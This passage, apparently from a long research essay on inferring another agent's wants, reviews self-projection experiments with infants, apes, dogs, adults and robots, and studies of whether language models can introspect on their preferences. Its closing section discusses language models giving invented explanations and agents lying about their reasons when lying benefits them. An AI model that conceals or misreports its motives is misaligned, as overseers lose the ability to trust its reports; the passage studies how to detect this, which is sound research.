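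Their rule takes the planner as given and compares only reward functions. Ben has to compare planners as well, so his list should include even the accounts he finds least plausible, if they make different predictions and are easy to test.

Finally, Ben has to check that each change affected only what he intended. He can ask Ann to repeat the terms of the order, to make sure she knows it is binding and the menu will be the same. He can offer the payment for something she has no reason to care about, such as taking a tray from the left-hand pile. If she ignores the money there too, he learns little about her choice of food from her refusal to switch to salad. He can assign the evening orders to randomly chosen days, so that neither the weather nor a new recipe explains the difference. He can also see whether she goes back to cake on the other days.

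Ben also needs to test advance ordering without temptation. On some evenings the café can offer only soup and salad for the next day. If neither dish tempts Ann, Ben's account predicts that she will choose the same dish in the evening as at the counter. If she picks salad in the evening and soup at the counter, ordering ahead changes something besides temptation. Ben has to find out what that is before he counts her advance order of salad over cake as evidence for his account.

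## Changing the observer's own experience

Ben has been trying to find out whether Ann decides as he does, assuming that he interprets her behaviour through his own experience, but he may be wrong about that. If his belief that Ann yields to temptation comes from reading that most people do, evidence that her planner differs from his gives him little reason to change his mind. A tester can find out how Ben reaches his judgement by changing his experience while Ann stays the same. Suppose a drug made him indifferent to tempting food for a month. If he then began to say that Ann simply likes cake, though she behaved as before, his view of her probably depended on his own experience.

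Psychologists developed this kind of test for animals and infants, who cannot explain their judgements. In 1998 Cecilia Heyes proposed what researchers now call the goggles test. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same except for the colour of their rims, but it can see through only one pair. Two people then put the goggles on, and the chimpanzee can beg either of them for food. It has never watched anybody else use the goggles, so if it prefers the person who can see, it must be drawing on what happened when it wore them. In another version, the tester gives two groups different experience of objects that look the same, then shows both groups the same scene, so the scene cannot explain a difference in what they expect.

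### Infants with blindfolds

Infants of 12 months will look where a blindfolded adult turns her head, as if she could see. Meltzoff and Brooks (2008), in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, tried to change this by giving infants experience of being unable to see. They randomly divided 96 infants into three groups of 32. With one group, an experimenter repeatedly held a black cloth between the infant's eyes and a toy, blocking the infant's view. The second group played the same game with a cloth that had a window cut in it, and the third played with the black cloth only while it lay flat on the table. The experimenter then covered her own eyes with the black cloth and turned towards one of two objects. In each of four trials, infants scored 1 for looking first at the same object, −1 for looking first at the other and 0 for looking at neither. The average total score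 was 0.12 for infants whose view had been blocked, 0.69 for the window group and 0.56 for the flat-cloth group.

By 18 months, infants no longer follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult, so Meltzoff and Brooks tried to teach 72 of them that a blindfolded adult could see. They made a trick cloth that looked opaque on the table but was transparent when held close to the eyes. Gaze-following scores averaged 1.04 for infants who had looked through the trick cloth, 0.12 for those who had experienced an ordinary opaque cloth, and 0.33 for those who had only seen the trick cloth lying flat. The two cloths looked alike, which makes this experiment cleaner than the one with younger infants, where the windowed cloth looked different from the adult's blindfold.

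Atsushi Senju and colleagues extended the method from sight to belief in 2011. Eighteen infants wore an opaque blindfold and 18 wore a trick one. All then watched a film in which an actor saw a puppet put a toy in the left-hand box. The puppet took the toy away after she had put on a blindfold. If she had not seen this happen, she would search on the left. When she took the blindfold off and was about to reach, 14 of the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked first towards the left, compared with 6 of those who had worn the trick one.

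### Apes and dogs

Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, adapted the infants' gaze test for 25 chimpanzees, using masks in place of blindfolds. The chimpanzees looked at the object that the masked experimenter faced in about 60 per cent of trials, regardless of whether they had found the mask opaque or transparent. They may follow a turning head so automatically that what they know about masks makes no difference.

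Karg and colleagues then gave 18 chimpanzees a reason to care what the experimenter could see. Food lay in two boxes, and she pulled it away if she saw a hand reaching for it. One box had an opaque lid and the other a lid of dark mesh. The chimpanzees could see through the mesh while the lids were open. Once the lids were closed, both looked opaque from where the chimpanzees sat, but the experimenter could still see through the mesh. The chimpanzees reached into the box with the opaque lid on about 56 per cent of trials, a slight preference. When she had left the room, they showed no preference between an opaque and a transparent lid. They did no better in later trials than in early ones, which counts against the possibility that they learned by trial and error to choose the opaque box because it was the only one that got them food.

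In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues ran a version of Senju's experiment with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. The apes learned at close range that a white barrier was either opaque or translucent. They then watched a film in which a man hid behind a similar barrier while a character in an ape costume moved an object from one box to another and then took it away. When the man came back and reached out between the boxes, the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked longer at the box where he had last seen the object. The others looked at both boxes for about the same time. However, only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during those seconds, and the two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first, so the evidence comes only from total looking time.

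Dogs failed a similar test. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, let pet dogs find out which of two coloured tunnels had a transparent screen inside and which had an opaque one. To check that the dogs remembered, the experimenter made chopping noises out of sight, and 23 of the 32 dogs in the first experiment went first to the tunnel they could see her through. Yet the dogs followed her gaze no more often when she looked through the transparent screen than through the opaque one, and in a competitive task they did not prefer to steal food from the place she could not see. This result is more informative than most failures because the memory check shows that these dogs knew about the screens and did not apply the knowledge to her.

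### Adults, and repeated experiments

Adults can work out what somebody sees through goggles if asked, but it is less certain whether they do so unprompted. People count the dots on a wall more slowly when a figure in the picture faces a different number of dots, and some psychologists concluded that they automatically take in the figure's view. Conway, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task*, gave 43 adults experience of two telescopes, one of which made the dots invisible. The usual delay appeared whichever telescope the figure looked through, and an arrow in place of the figure also caused a delay. In another experiment, with 57 adults, the delay was 49 milliseconds when the figure wore opaque goggles and 22 when it wore transparent ones. If people were tracking what the figure saw, the opaque goggles should have removed the delay.

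Rothmaler and Grosse Wiesmann (2023), in *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task*, tested 234 adults online and in a laboratory. In the online experiment, the time people took to spot an object did not depend on whether a blindfolded woman had a true or false belief about where it was. The data were about seven times more probable if her belief had no effect than if it had one. The online participants had only read which blindfold was transparent, so their results are little evidence about the effects of first-hand experience. When people were asked to detect where the woman reached, their own knowledge of the object's location influenced them.

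Most attempts to repeat the infant research have used Senju and colleagues' eye-tracking method without the blindfolds. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports two failures to reproduce the method's original result, with 48 and then 78 children. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021), 160 toddlers watched the original films, and only about half looked towards the place where the actor was about to reach. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Koleini, Kona and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration of many laboratories, found that where 703 adults looked depended on whether an agent knew something, but found no such difference in 521 toddlers. These failures weaken the evidence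 from children's looks towards boxes more than they weaken the evidence from Meltzoff and Brooks, who measured gaze following and both increased and reduced it.

### A rule about cloth

The infants may have learned only about the blindfold, not about minds. A child who finds a cloth heavy expects it to be heavy for everyone, without needing to imagine how it feels for an adult to lift it. Similarly, the infants may have learned that the blindfold blocks the line between a face and an object. They could then combine this with a rule learned from watching people, such as that people ignore things behind a barrier.

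Meltzoff and Brooks set out three interpretations of their results. The infants may attribute their own experience of seeing or not seeing to the adult. They may learn only that the cloth is opaque. Or they may learn an abstract relation between a viewer, a barrier and an object, which applies equally to themselves and others. Meltzoff and Brooks see special merit in the third interpretation. They add that even a child who learns only about the cloth has learned how it affects the child's own sight and then applied that to someone else.

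That reply shows that self-experience matters, but it leaves open how much of the self the observer projects. In one attempt to exclude the line-of-sight rule, Conway and colleagues used two transparent telescopes, so a person's past experience of barriers would not explain why only one hid the dots. A positive result would have been hard to explain by such a rule, but the result was negative. Meltzoff and Brooks suggest testing whether infants extend the lesson to puppets and robots. An infant who applied it to everything with a face-like front would seem less likely to be reasoning from "she is like me".

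A tester could also change the observer and leave the object alone. If eye drops blurred Ben's sight for a morning and he began to assume that Ann could not read the menu, he would not be relying on a fact about the menu. None of the blindfold experiments changed the observer while leaving the object alone. They concern only what another individual can see or know, which belongs to B, the agent's beliefs, in the notation used earlier. They did not alter what the infants or apes wanted, or how they turned wants into choices. An infant could pass all of these tests without assuming anything about the adult's planner or reward function.

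### Using oneself and being right

The trick blindfold led the 18-month-olds to a false conclusion. The adult wore the ordinary opaque cloth and could not see the object, but the infants who followed her gaze credited her with sight because they had seen through a similar cloth. As far as anyone can tell, the 12-month-olds who had lost sight of the toys reasoned in the same way, but reached a correct conclusion.

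If two groups expect different things of the same person in the same situation, at least one group's expectation is inaccurate. A test that uses this difference to show that observers judge others by themselves therefore works partly by making some observers wrong. Whether observers are usually right depends on how often other people resemble them in the relevant respect.

People may often use their own beliefs to predict what others will do. Wang and Leslie (2021), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, found that preschoolers and adults tend to look where a person would go if that person shared the observer's belief. Wang and Leslie argue that this is a rational prior rather than a failure of understanding. Two people in the same room usually agree about where the chocolate is, so assuming a shared belief goes wrong mainly in cases like Maxi's, where one of them has missed something.

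### When projection is accurate

Social psychologists first treated projection as an error. In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around a campus wearing a sign that advertised a restaurant. Those who agreed estimated that 62 per cent of other students would also agree, while those who refused estimated 33 per cent. Ross and his colleagues called this the false consensus effect.

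Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that a person's own choice is evidence about other people, because it is a sample of one. Suppose Ben has no idea what share of people, x, yield to temptation, so he considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. He then learns that he yields himself. His best estimate of x becomes:

E[x | Ben yields] = ∫x² dx ÷ ∫x dx = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

Someone who doesn't yield would get 1/3 by the same reasoning. The students' estimates were close to these figures, so the gap between the two groups does not by itself show that either group reasoned badly.

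The argument requires that Ben be a typical member of Ann's group and that he give his own case no more weight than anyone else's. If he learned that 30 out of 100 other people yield, his estimate should fall to 32/103, or 31 per cent. Leaving out his own case would lower it by less than one percentage point.

Stephen Hoch had asked in 1987 whether projection helps people predict the attitudes of others, and found that many of them would have done better to project more. How much a person should project depends on how similar they are to the target and on what else they know. If Ben has only the average attitude and his own to go on, and attitudes vary equally in both groups, the best linear estimate is:

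estimate = average + r × (Ben's attitude − average)

Here r is the correlation between Ben's attitudes and those of the people he is judging. If the average liking for salad is 50 on a scale of 100, Ben's is 80 and r is 0.4, he should guess that theirs is 62. If r is 0, he should ignore his own taste.

In 2017 Tommaso Tarantola and colleagues reported that people learning another person's preferences began with a prior based on their own. This prior's effect on learning faded as evidence came in, though people's own preferences continued to influence their answers. The researchers also found that starting from one's own preferences can improve performance when the evidence is uncertain. In 2022 Joe Barnby, Nichola Raihani and Peter Dayan had 697 people predict how a partner would divide money. Participants again started from their own preferences, and predicted better when their partner's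 were similar.

All of this measures behavioural fit. Participants in the money task succeed if they predict the partner's next division, and the researchers estimate two people's similarity by fitting the same model of choice to both. Two people who divide money alike will come out as similar even if one is generous and the other wants to look generous. Dawes's calculation has the same limit. Ben can count how many people buy cake, but the figure of 30 in 100 who yield to temptation assumes that somebody has already separated them from the buyers who like cake. Without that separation, he cannot discover that he should project his planner less.

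### What language models have assumed

A language model can learn about people from a vast amount of text, so it may not need to start from itself. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues compared five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3, with a large collection of human choices between gambles. Both when predicting people's choices and when simulating them, the models followed the rule of taking the gamble with the higher average payoff more closely than people did. In another test, the models inferred what somebody wanted from that person's choices, and their inferences correlated strongly with people's. People also tend to interpret others as choosing rationally, so a model can agree with human judges about what Ann wants and share their mistake.

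That result describes models of 2024, and training on human choices can change a model's predictions, so a tester would have to repeat the comparison on current models. Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a later Llama model on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. They reported in 2025 that it predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment. But a model could predict irrational choices well and still be wrong about the wants behind them. Neither group of researchers altered a model's own choices and then checked whether its assumptions about people changed too, so we can't tell from their results whether the models were projecting or repeating what they had learned from text.

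### The same test for a machine

Programmers have deliberately built some robots to project their own experience onto others. Chung, Friesen and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, modelled the blindfold experiment with a simulated robot. The robot learns how its own head movements bring a target into view, then uses a copy of what it has learned to interpret another agent's movements. If it has also learned that no movement brings a target into view when it is blindfolded, it infers that a blindfolded agent could be looking for anything. Without that experience, it follows the blindfolded agent's gaze. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*, designed a humanoid robot that learns about visual access from its own experience and uses this to reason about another's beliefs. Such programs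 show that projection could produce the infants' behaviour, but they can't show whether a machine projects when nobody designed it to.

For that, a tester can use identical copies of the observer, which are unavailable with infants. Suppose a café robot has learned to serve customers by watching them. The tester makes forty copies and fits half with a camera that cannot detect red. After the copies train further with their cameras, each receives the same record of another robot passing a red sign announcing salad and taking cake. The record lists positions and movements and describes the sign, so the altered camera does not change what a copy knows about the scene. This precaution addresses an objection Heyes raised to the infant experiment, that one group might have watched the film more attentively than the other.

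If the copies project their own sight onto the other robot, they should draw the conclusions below. The other robot wants cake in the first two cases and salad in the last two. It takes salad only if it wants salad and has noticed the sign.

| Observer's camera | Other robot's camera | Other robot wants | Observer's conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects red | Detects red | cake | It saw the sign and prefers cake | right |
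| Misses red | Detects red | cake | It missed the sign, so its wants are unclear | overlooks good evidence |
| Detects red | Misses red | salad | It saw the sign and prefers cake | wrong |
| Misses red | Misses red | salad | It missed the sign, so its wants are unclear | rightly undecided |

Comparing the two kinds of observer shows whether they use themselves as a model. The tester can also score whether they are right about the other robot, because the tester chose its camera and its reward. More copies with ordinary cameras could read a description of the defect. If they reach the same conclusions as the copies that have the defect, information about it is enough and first-hand experience may add nothing.

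A copy might still have learned a rule about objects, namely that red signs are invisible. The tester can make this less likely by altering a skill instead. The tester could limit some copies to planning three steps ahead, then show all the copies a robot that takes a small reward nearby and leaves a larger one ten steps away. Limited copies that project should allow that the robot never considered the larger reward, while unaltered copies should conclude that it prefers the smaller one. Unlike the blindfolds, this version tests the planner itself. However, a limited copy may be unable to work out what a better planner would do. To check this, the tester can give it the long plans, tell it that the robot considered all of them, and see whether it now reaches the same conclusion as the unaltered copies. If it does, it can follow a long plan, and its earlier answer probably came from what it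 assumed about the robot.

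## Asking the other agent for its reasons

Ben could also ask Ann why she buys cake. Suppose she sighs and says she should have had the salad. He may feel that this settles the matter, because her answer seems to show what she wants, which her purchases never did.

But talking is something Ann does, so her answers are part of her policy, and Theorem 1 applies to them as it does to her purchases. A woman who loves cake but wants to seem careful about her health might say the same thing. To learn from the answer, Ben needs a linking assumption, such as one Armstrong discusses in *Normative assumptions*, that stated regret is accurate. If Ben adopts it, he can drop the accounts on which Ann wants cake or wants nothing. Two accounts remain. Either she yields to temptation, or she reliably picks what she wants least. On the second account, her honesty must be another failure, because she wants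 to hide her wish for salad and does the opposite. Ben could use the advance order to tell these two accounts apart.

The assumption is also sometimes false. Many people say "I really shouldn't have" after a dessert they enjoyed and would order again. Armstrong objects to filtering out such remarks with a machine trained on statements that people have labelled as sincere or insincere, because the labels are also human answers. Someone who misstates their motives may also misstate whether they were sincere, and if other people supply the labels, the machine learns those people's biases. Ben therefore has to find out how often a given kind of speaker is right about a given kind of question.

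### What people can say about their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one study, 52 shoppers said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". This doubled the rate at which they later gave related answers, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The students said they chose Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it.

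Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice. These explanations are right when the plausible cause is the real one. Nisbett and Wilson had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. They also conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

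People can even explain choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in 13 per cent of the 354 rounds with a swap, and in no more than 26 per cent when their answers in a later interview were included. Raters found the explanations for these unmade choices as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations for real ones. Some people named a feature that only the substituted face had, while others gave a reason that could only apply to the face they had chosen.

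So if Ann sounds sure of her reasons, Ben learns little about whether they are her real ones. The card trick does not show that people invent their reasons when nobody has swapped the cards, though Johansson and colleagues mention that possibility as a radical reading of their results.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, after five studies with 1,144 people. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described in a table of nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and what method they had used, for example relying on a single attribute or counting several attributes equally. The researchers fitted models of these methods to each person's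 choices and compared the results with the reports.

On average, a person's reported weights correlated with the fitted weights at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films. (A correlation of 1 means the weights rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Between 35 and 47 per cent of people described their method entirely correctly, compared with the roughly 17 per cent expected from guessing. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average prediction was 0.44. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the two correlations for homes only to 0.75 and 0.82.

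Most earlier researchers had assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds up the results, but only 40 per cent of the people in these studies did so. An observer who assumes the wrong planner can misjudge both what people want and how well they know themselves. Morris and colleagues think this mistake led earlier researchers to mischaracterise people's awareness.

The conditions also favoured accurate reports. The attributes were set out in a table, people had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and the researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The shoppers who judged the stockings had no reason to think about position. People may know how much weight they gave to things they were considering and still miss influences they never considered. The pull of a cake within reach could be something people consider or something they miss. Like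 the effect of the stockings' position, it depends on where things are, but most people have heard of temptation and some watch out for it.

Even under these conditions, individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured predicted a person's accuracy, including how insightful people thought they were. Ben therefore can't assume the average accuracy applies to Ann without testing her.

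The high correlations also do not answer Ben's question, which is how much of the weight a person gives cake is a want and how much is a temptation. At the counter, a woman who likes cake and a woman who is tempted by it both give it a large weight, and both could report that weight accurately. These studies did not ask people to separate wants from temptations.

### Faithful reports and grounded reports

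A report is faithful if it matches how the agent decides, and grounded if the process it describes causes the report. Suppose Ann yields to temptation and tells Ben so. If she says it because she has noticed herself yielding, her report is both faithful and grounded. If she says it only because she read in a magazine that nobody can resist cake, it is faithful but not grounded. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) draws this distinction for language models. It calls an agent whose report is faithful but not grounded a "correct confabulator", and uses the word "introspection" only for reports that are both.

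Grounding matters to Ben partly because he wants to know what Ann would do in situations he has not seen. If she stops finding cake tempting, a grounded report should change too, but if her report came from the magazine, she may go on repeating it. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, make the same point about AI systems, whose fixed beliefs about themselves may be wrong in circumstances unlike their training.

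The other reason is that Ann may work out her motives by noticing that she buys cake every day and asking what that suggests about her. She would then be using evidence Ben already has, so her answer couldn't help him choose between accounts that fit that evidence equally well. He needs her to know something about her decisions that he can't learn from her behaviour.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) makes a requirement of this kind part of its definition of introspection. Under that definition, a system introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The paper responds to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025), which proposes a "lightweight" definition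 under which a model introspects if it correctly describes an internal state and that state helps to cause the description. A model could meet the lightweight definition by writing a sentence, noticing that the sentence is odd, and concluding that its temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it picks words) must be high. Song and colleagues compare this with a person who wakes up, looks at a thermometer that somebody used on them in their sleep, and announces that they have a fever, which anyone else could have learned by reading the same thermometer.

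Researchers asked four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families to write a sentence and judge their own temperature setting. Whatever the real setting was, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it from the same text. Other experiments have had different results. In one described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. The survey calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

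Morris and colleagues made a similar comparison for people in their last two studies. They showed each of 421 observers all the choices of one person from the earlier studies, and paid the observers according to how accurately they described that person's weights and method. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. Those people must have used something that the observers lacked. It may have been introspection, or memories of earlier choices, though people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

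The observers' results also bear on the self-derived prior, because observers who were demographically more similar to the other person were no better at describing how that person chose. Age, race and similar traits are a crude measure of whether two people share a planner, but Ben should not assume that he understands Ann better because they have similar backgrounds.

### When speaker and listener share a theory

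Two people may give the same reason for a choice because they have learned the same folk theory of motives (the everyday account of why people do things), even if they decide differently. Suppose Ben asks Ann why she buys cake every day, and she says she can't resist it. Ben would say the same about himself, but they both grew up hearing that cake is hard to resist, and either of them might give that explanation for anyone who buys it every day.

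An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, described by Nisbett and Wilson, shows how misleading such agreement can be. Women read a file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They were given different versions, which varied in whether the applicant was described as attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. The experiment also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged the applicant in four respects and said how the five factors had influenced each judgement. Outsiders who had not seen the file said how the same factors would influence their own judgements. The table gives correlations across the five factors.

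| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions | Readers' reports and actual influences |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

An outsider who asked the readers for their reasons would have heard roughly what they expected for all four judgements, but only the reasons for the intelligence judgement would have been accurate. Readers did better there because people share a good theory of what makes someone seem intelligent. Outsiders predicted those influences as accurately as readers reported them, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed crediting people with awareness of an influence only if their reports are more accurate than outsiders' predictions.

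*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that similar answers from participants and observers don't show that participants lack access to their own processes. Two people can agree because both are right, even if they reached the answer in different ways. The last column of the table partly meets this objection, since on three judgements the two groups agreed and were wrong. But each correlation rests on only five factors and compares group averages, which could hide individual readers who knew what had influenced them. Critics who later reanalysed the data found signs that readers had some access to their own judgements. The experiment is better evidence that people can agree without being accurate than that they never know their own reasons.

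A simple model shows how much agreement is worth. Let g be the probability that Ann's report is grounded, and assume that a grounded report is always correct. If it isn't grounded, she repeats the folk theory, which leads her to blame temptation with probability f. The likelihood ratio between yielding to temptation and simply liking cake is then:

P(she blames temptation | she yields) / P(she blames temptation | she likes cake) = 1 + g / [(1 − g) × f]

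If g is 0.2 and f is 0.9, the ratio is about 1.3, so her answer hardly matters. If g rises to 0.8, the ratio is 5.4. If g is 0.2 but f is only 0.05, meaning that the folk theory would rarely lead her to blame temptation, the ratio is 6. Ben can therefore learn more from an answer that the folk theory would rarely have led her to give.

The folk theory also affects which influences people call wants. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong imagines three reasons why someone might offer more money for the same product. They may have heard a large but irrelevant number, the seller may have complimented them, or the seller may have complimented them in front of the whole world. He would call the first a bias and the last perfectly rational, with the second somewhere in between. He attributes the difference to the stories people share about themselves, in which a few strong emotions count as real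 sources of preference and small isolated urges count as quirks. Ann may call her urge for cake a temptation because her culture classes it as one. If she had grown up believing cake was good for her, she might have called the same urge a healthy appetite.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

A tester can prevent reliance on the folk theory by giving an agent random preferences. If someone is as likely to want a small, dark flat as a large, bright one, knowing what people generally want doesn't help in reporting what this person wants.

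Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with the language models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 tasks in which the model chose something for a character, such as a flat for Macbeth or a refrigerator for Thor. The options in each task differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They trained both models on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training data. They then gave the models new choices and estimated the weights each model was using. These estimates correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

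They then asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. Each question had its own conversation, so the models could not infer the answer from their earlier choices. The correlations between the reported weights and the weights the models were using were 0.54 and 0.50.

Using random weights does not completely rule out common sense as an explanation for the models' accuracy. Training might have left some of their original preferences in place, and a trained model could have reported those correctly just by describing ordinary tastes. Plunkett and colleagues therefore asked the original, untrained models the same questions and compared their answers with the weights the trained models were using. The correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense could explain very little of the trained models' accuracy.

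The untrained model is a control, like the outsiders in the job-applicant experiment. It has the same general knowledge as the trained model but not the preferences acquired in training. If its answers had been as accurate as the trained model's, the trained model's reports would have been no evidence that it knew anything about its own decisions.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models to report correctly for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The same kind of training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled, such as which cereal the model thought Jean Valjean would prefer. Those correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

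These last figures are harder to interpret, because common sense probably influences both which cereal a model chooses for Jean Valjean and how it describes the choice. Atkinson and colleagues found that all but the smallest of the untrained models they tested described their choices more accurately than chance, and they suspect common sense is the reason. The extra training used random weights, so GPT-4o can't have learned new facts about what people like from it, but it may have learned to express its existing knowledge as numbers.

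### Tracing a report to its cause

Even with random preferences, a faithful report may not be grounded. Morris and Plunkett call the problem causal bypassing. When a researcher changes an agent's internal state and its reports change to match, the intervention may have caused both changes separately, rather than the new state causing the new reports. Training on Macbeth's choices might give a model a set of weights and, independently, a habit of stating the right numbers when asked about Macbeth. Plunkett and colleagues accept that their results allow for this and do not claim that their models introspect.

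Morris and Plunkett thought one experiment had avoided the problem. In 2025 Jack Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept, such as writing in capital letters, to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials it said yes and named the concept. A pattern for capital letters has nothing to do with tampering, so it seemed unlikely to produce a "yes" unless the model had detected the change. One reader of Morris and Plunkett's post suggested instead that the pattern might make the model inclined to talk about capital letters, and that saying "yes" would let it do so. Lindsey then reworded the question so that a model answering "no" could also talk about a concept of its choice, and the results were similar. The reader found this reassuring but still wanted more experiments.

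Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the network for the cause of reports. They repeated the random-preference experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models, and stored the new preferences in adapters, small sets of added weights that can be trained without changing the original network. After 1,000 training steps, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters correlated with the assigned preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. An observer who saw only the choices would have noticed little difference between the two versions.

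Smaller models also learned to make the right choices, but not to report them. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, their reports tended to be the opposite of the truth, and Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain why. A listener who believed those reports would have done worse than one who ignored them.

To find out what had changed in the largest model, the researchers switched off successive layers of the adapter. The version that reported faithfully depended on layers five or six earlier than the version that did not. They suspect that a model can put a preference into words only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing language machinery to use. In a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more faithful than training all of them, while training only later layers did not. A faithfully reporting version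 of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 also relied on early layers, though in that family faithful reporting did not lag behind good choices.

Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether faithful models use the same parts of the network to choose and to report. They built 32 pairs of models, training each pair on the choices of one new character. One model in each pair started from the 1,000-step version and the other from the 3,000-step version. All 64 made choices that fitted the character closely, but only those built on the later version reported their preferences faithfully. The researchers then used a method called attribution patching, in which they gradually turned up each model's new adapter and estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the change in output. They did this separately for choices and reports, then calculated how similar the two sets of contributions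 were. A score of 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions, and a score near 0 that the two sets had little in common. Faithful models averaged 0.34 and unfaithful ones 0.08.

These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. They ranked the adapter's weight matrices (the blocks of numbers that make it up) by their importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as faithful ones to recover the same share of the effect. This is evidence against causal bypassing, because a separate habit of stating the right numbers could be stored in different weights from those that drive the choices.

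The method separates groups of models better than it identifies individual ones. The faithful models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so a model that scored 0.1 would be less than one standard deviation below the faithful average and also very close to the unfaithful average. Atkinson and colleagues treat a high score as good evidence of a faithful report but a low score as only weak evidence against one, since a model that confabulated a correct report could also score low.

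Every faithful model was built on the later version and every unfaithful one on the earlier version, so the score might reflect some other difference between the versions. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment, which used only the 1,000-step version and compared 100 characters for whom the model's reports varied in accuracy. The correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.197 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375), and they describe this as preliminary evidence, not a finding in its own right. All of these experiments used simple preferences over five attributes, so nobody yet knows whether the method would work for a motive as complicated as Ann's.

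### Lies

Ann may know why she buys cake but not want to tell Ben. A listener can easily mistake an invented reason for a lie, or the reverse. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes games in which a language model is supposed to hold a secret choice. When the researchers supplied a choice and a reason beforehand, the model later gave that reason. When a choice emerged only during the game, the model's explanation fitted that choice, but the stated reason need not have caused it. A false explanation in the second case might not be a lie, because there may have been no true reason for the choice that the model could hide.

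Tests with random preferences can miss a liar, because an agent with nothing to gain from lying may report honestly in the test and lie when it would benefit. A high attribution score doesn't prove honesty either. An agent may have to consult a preference in order to conceal it, so a lie could depend on the same parts of the network as the choice. A tester should therefore include trials in which the agent gains by misleading the listener, and score them separately.

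### Deciding when to trust a reporter

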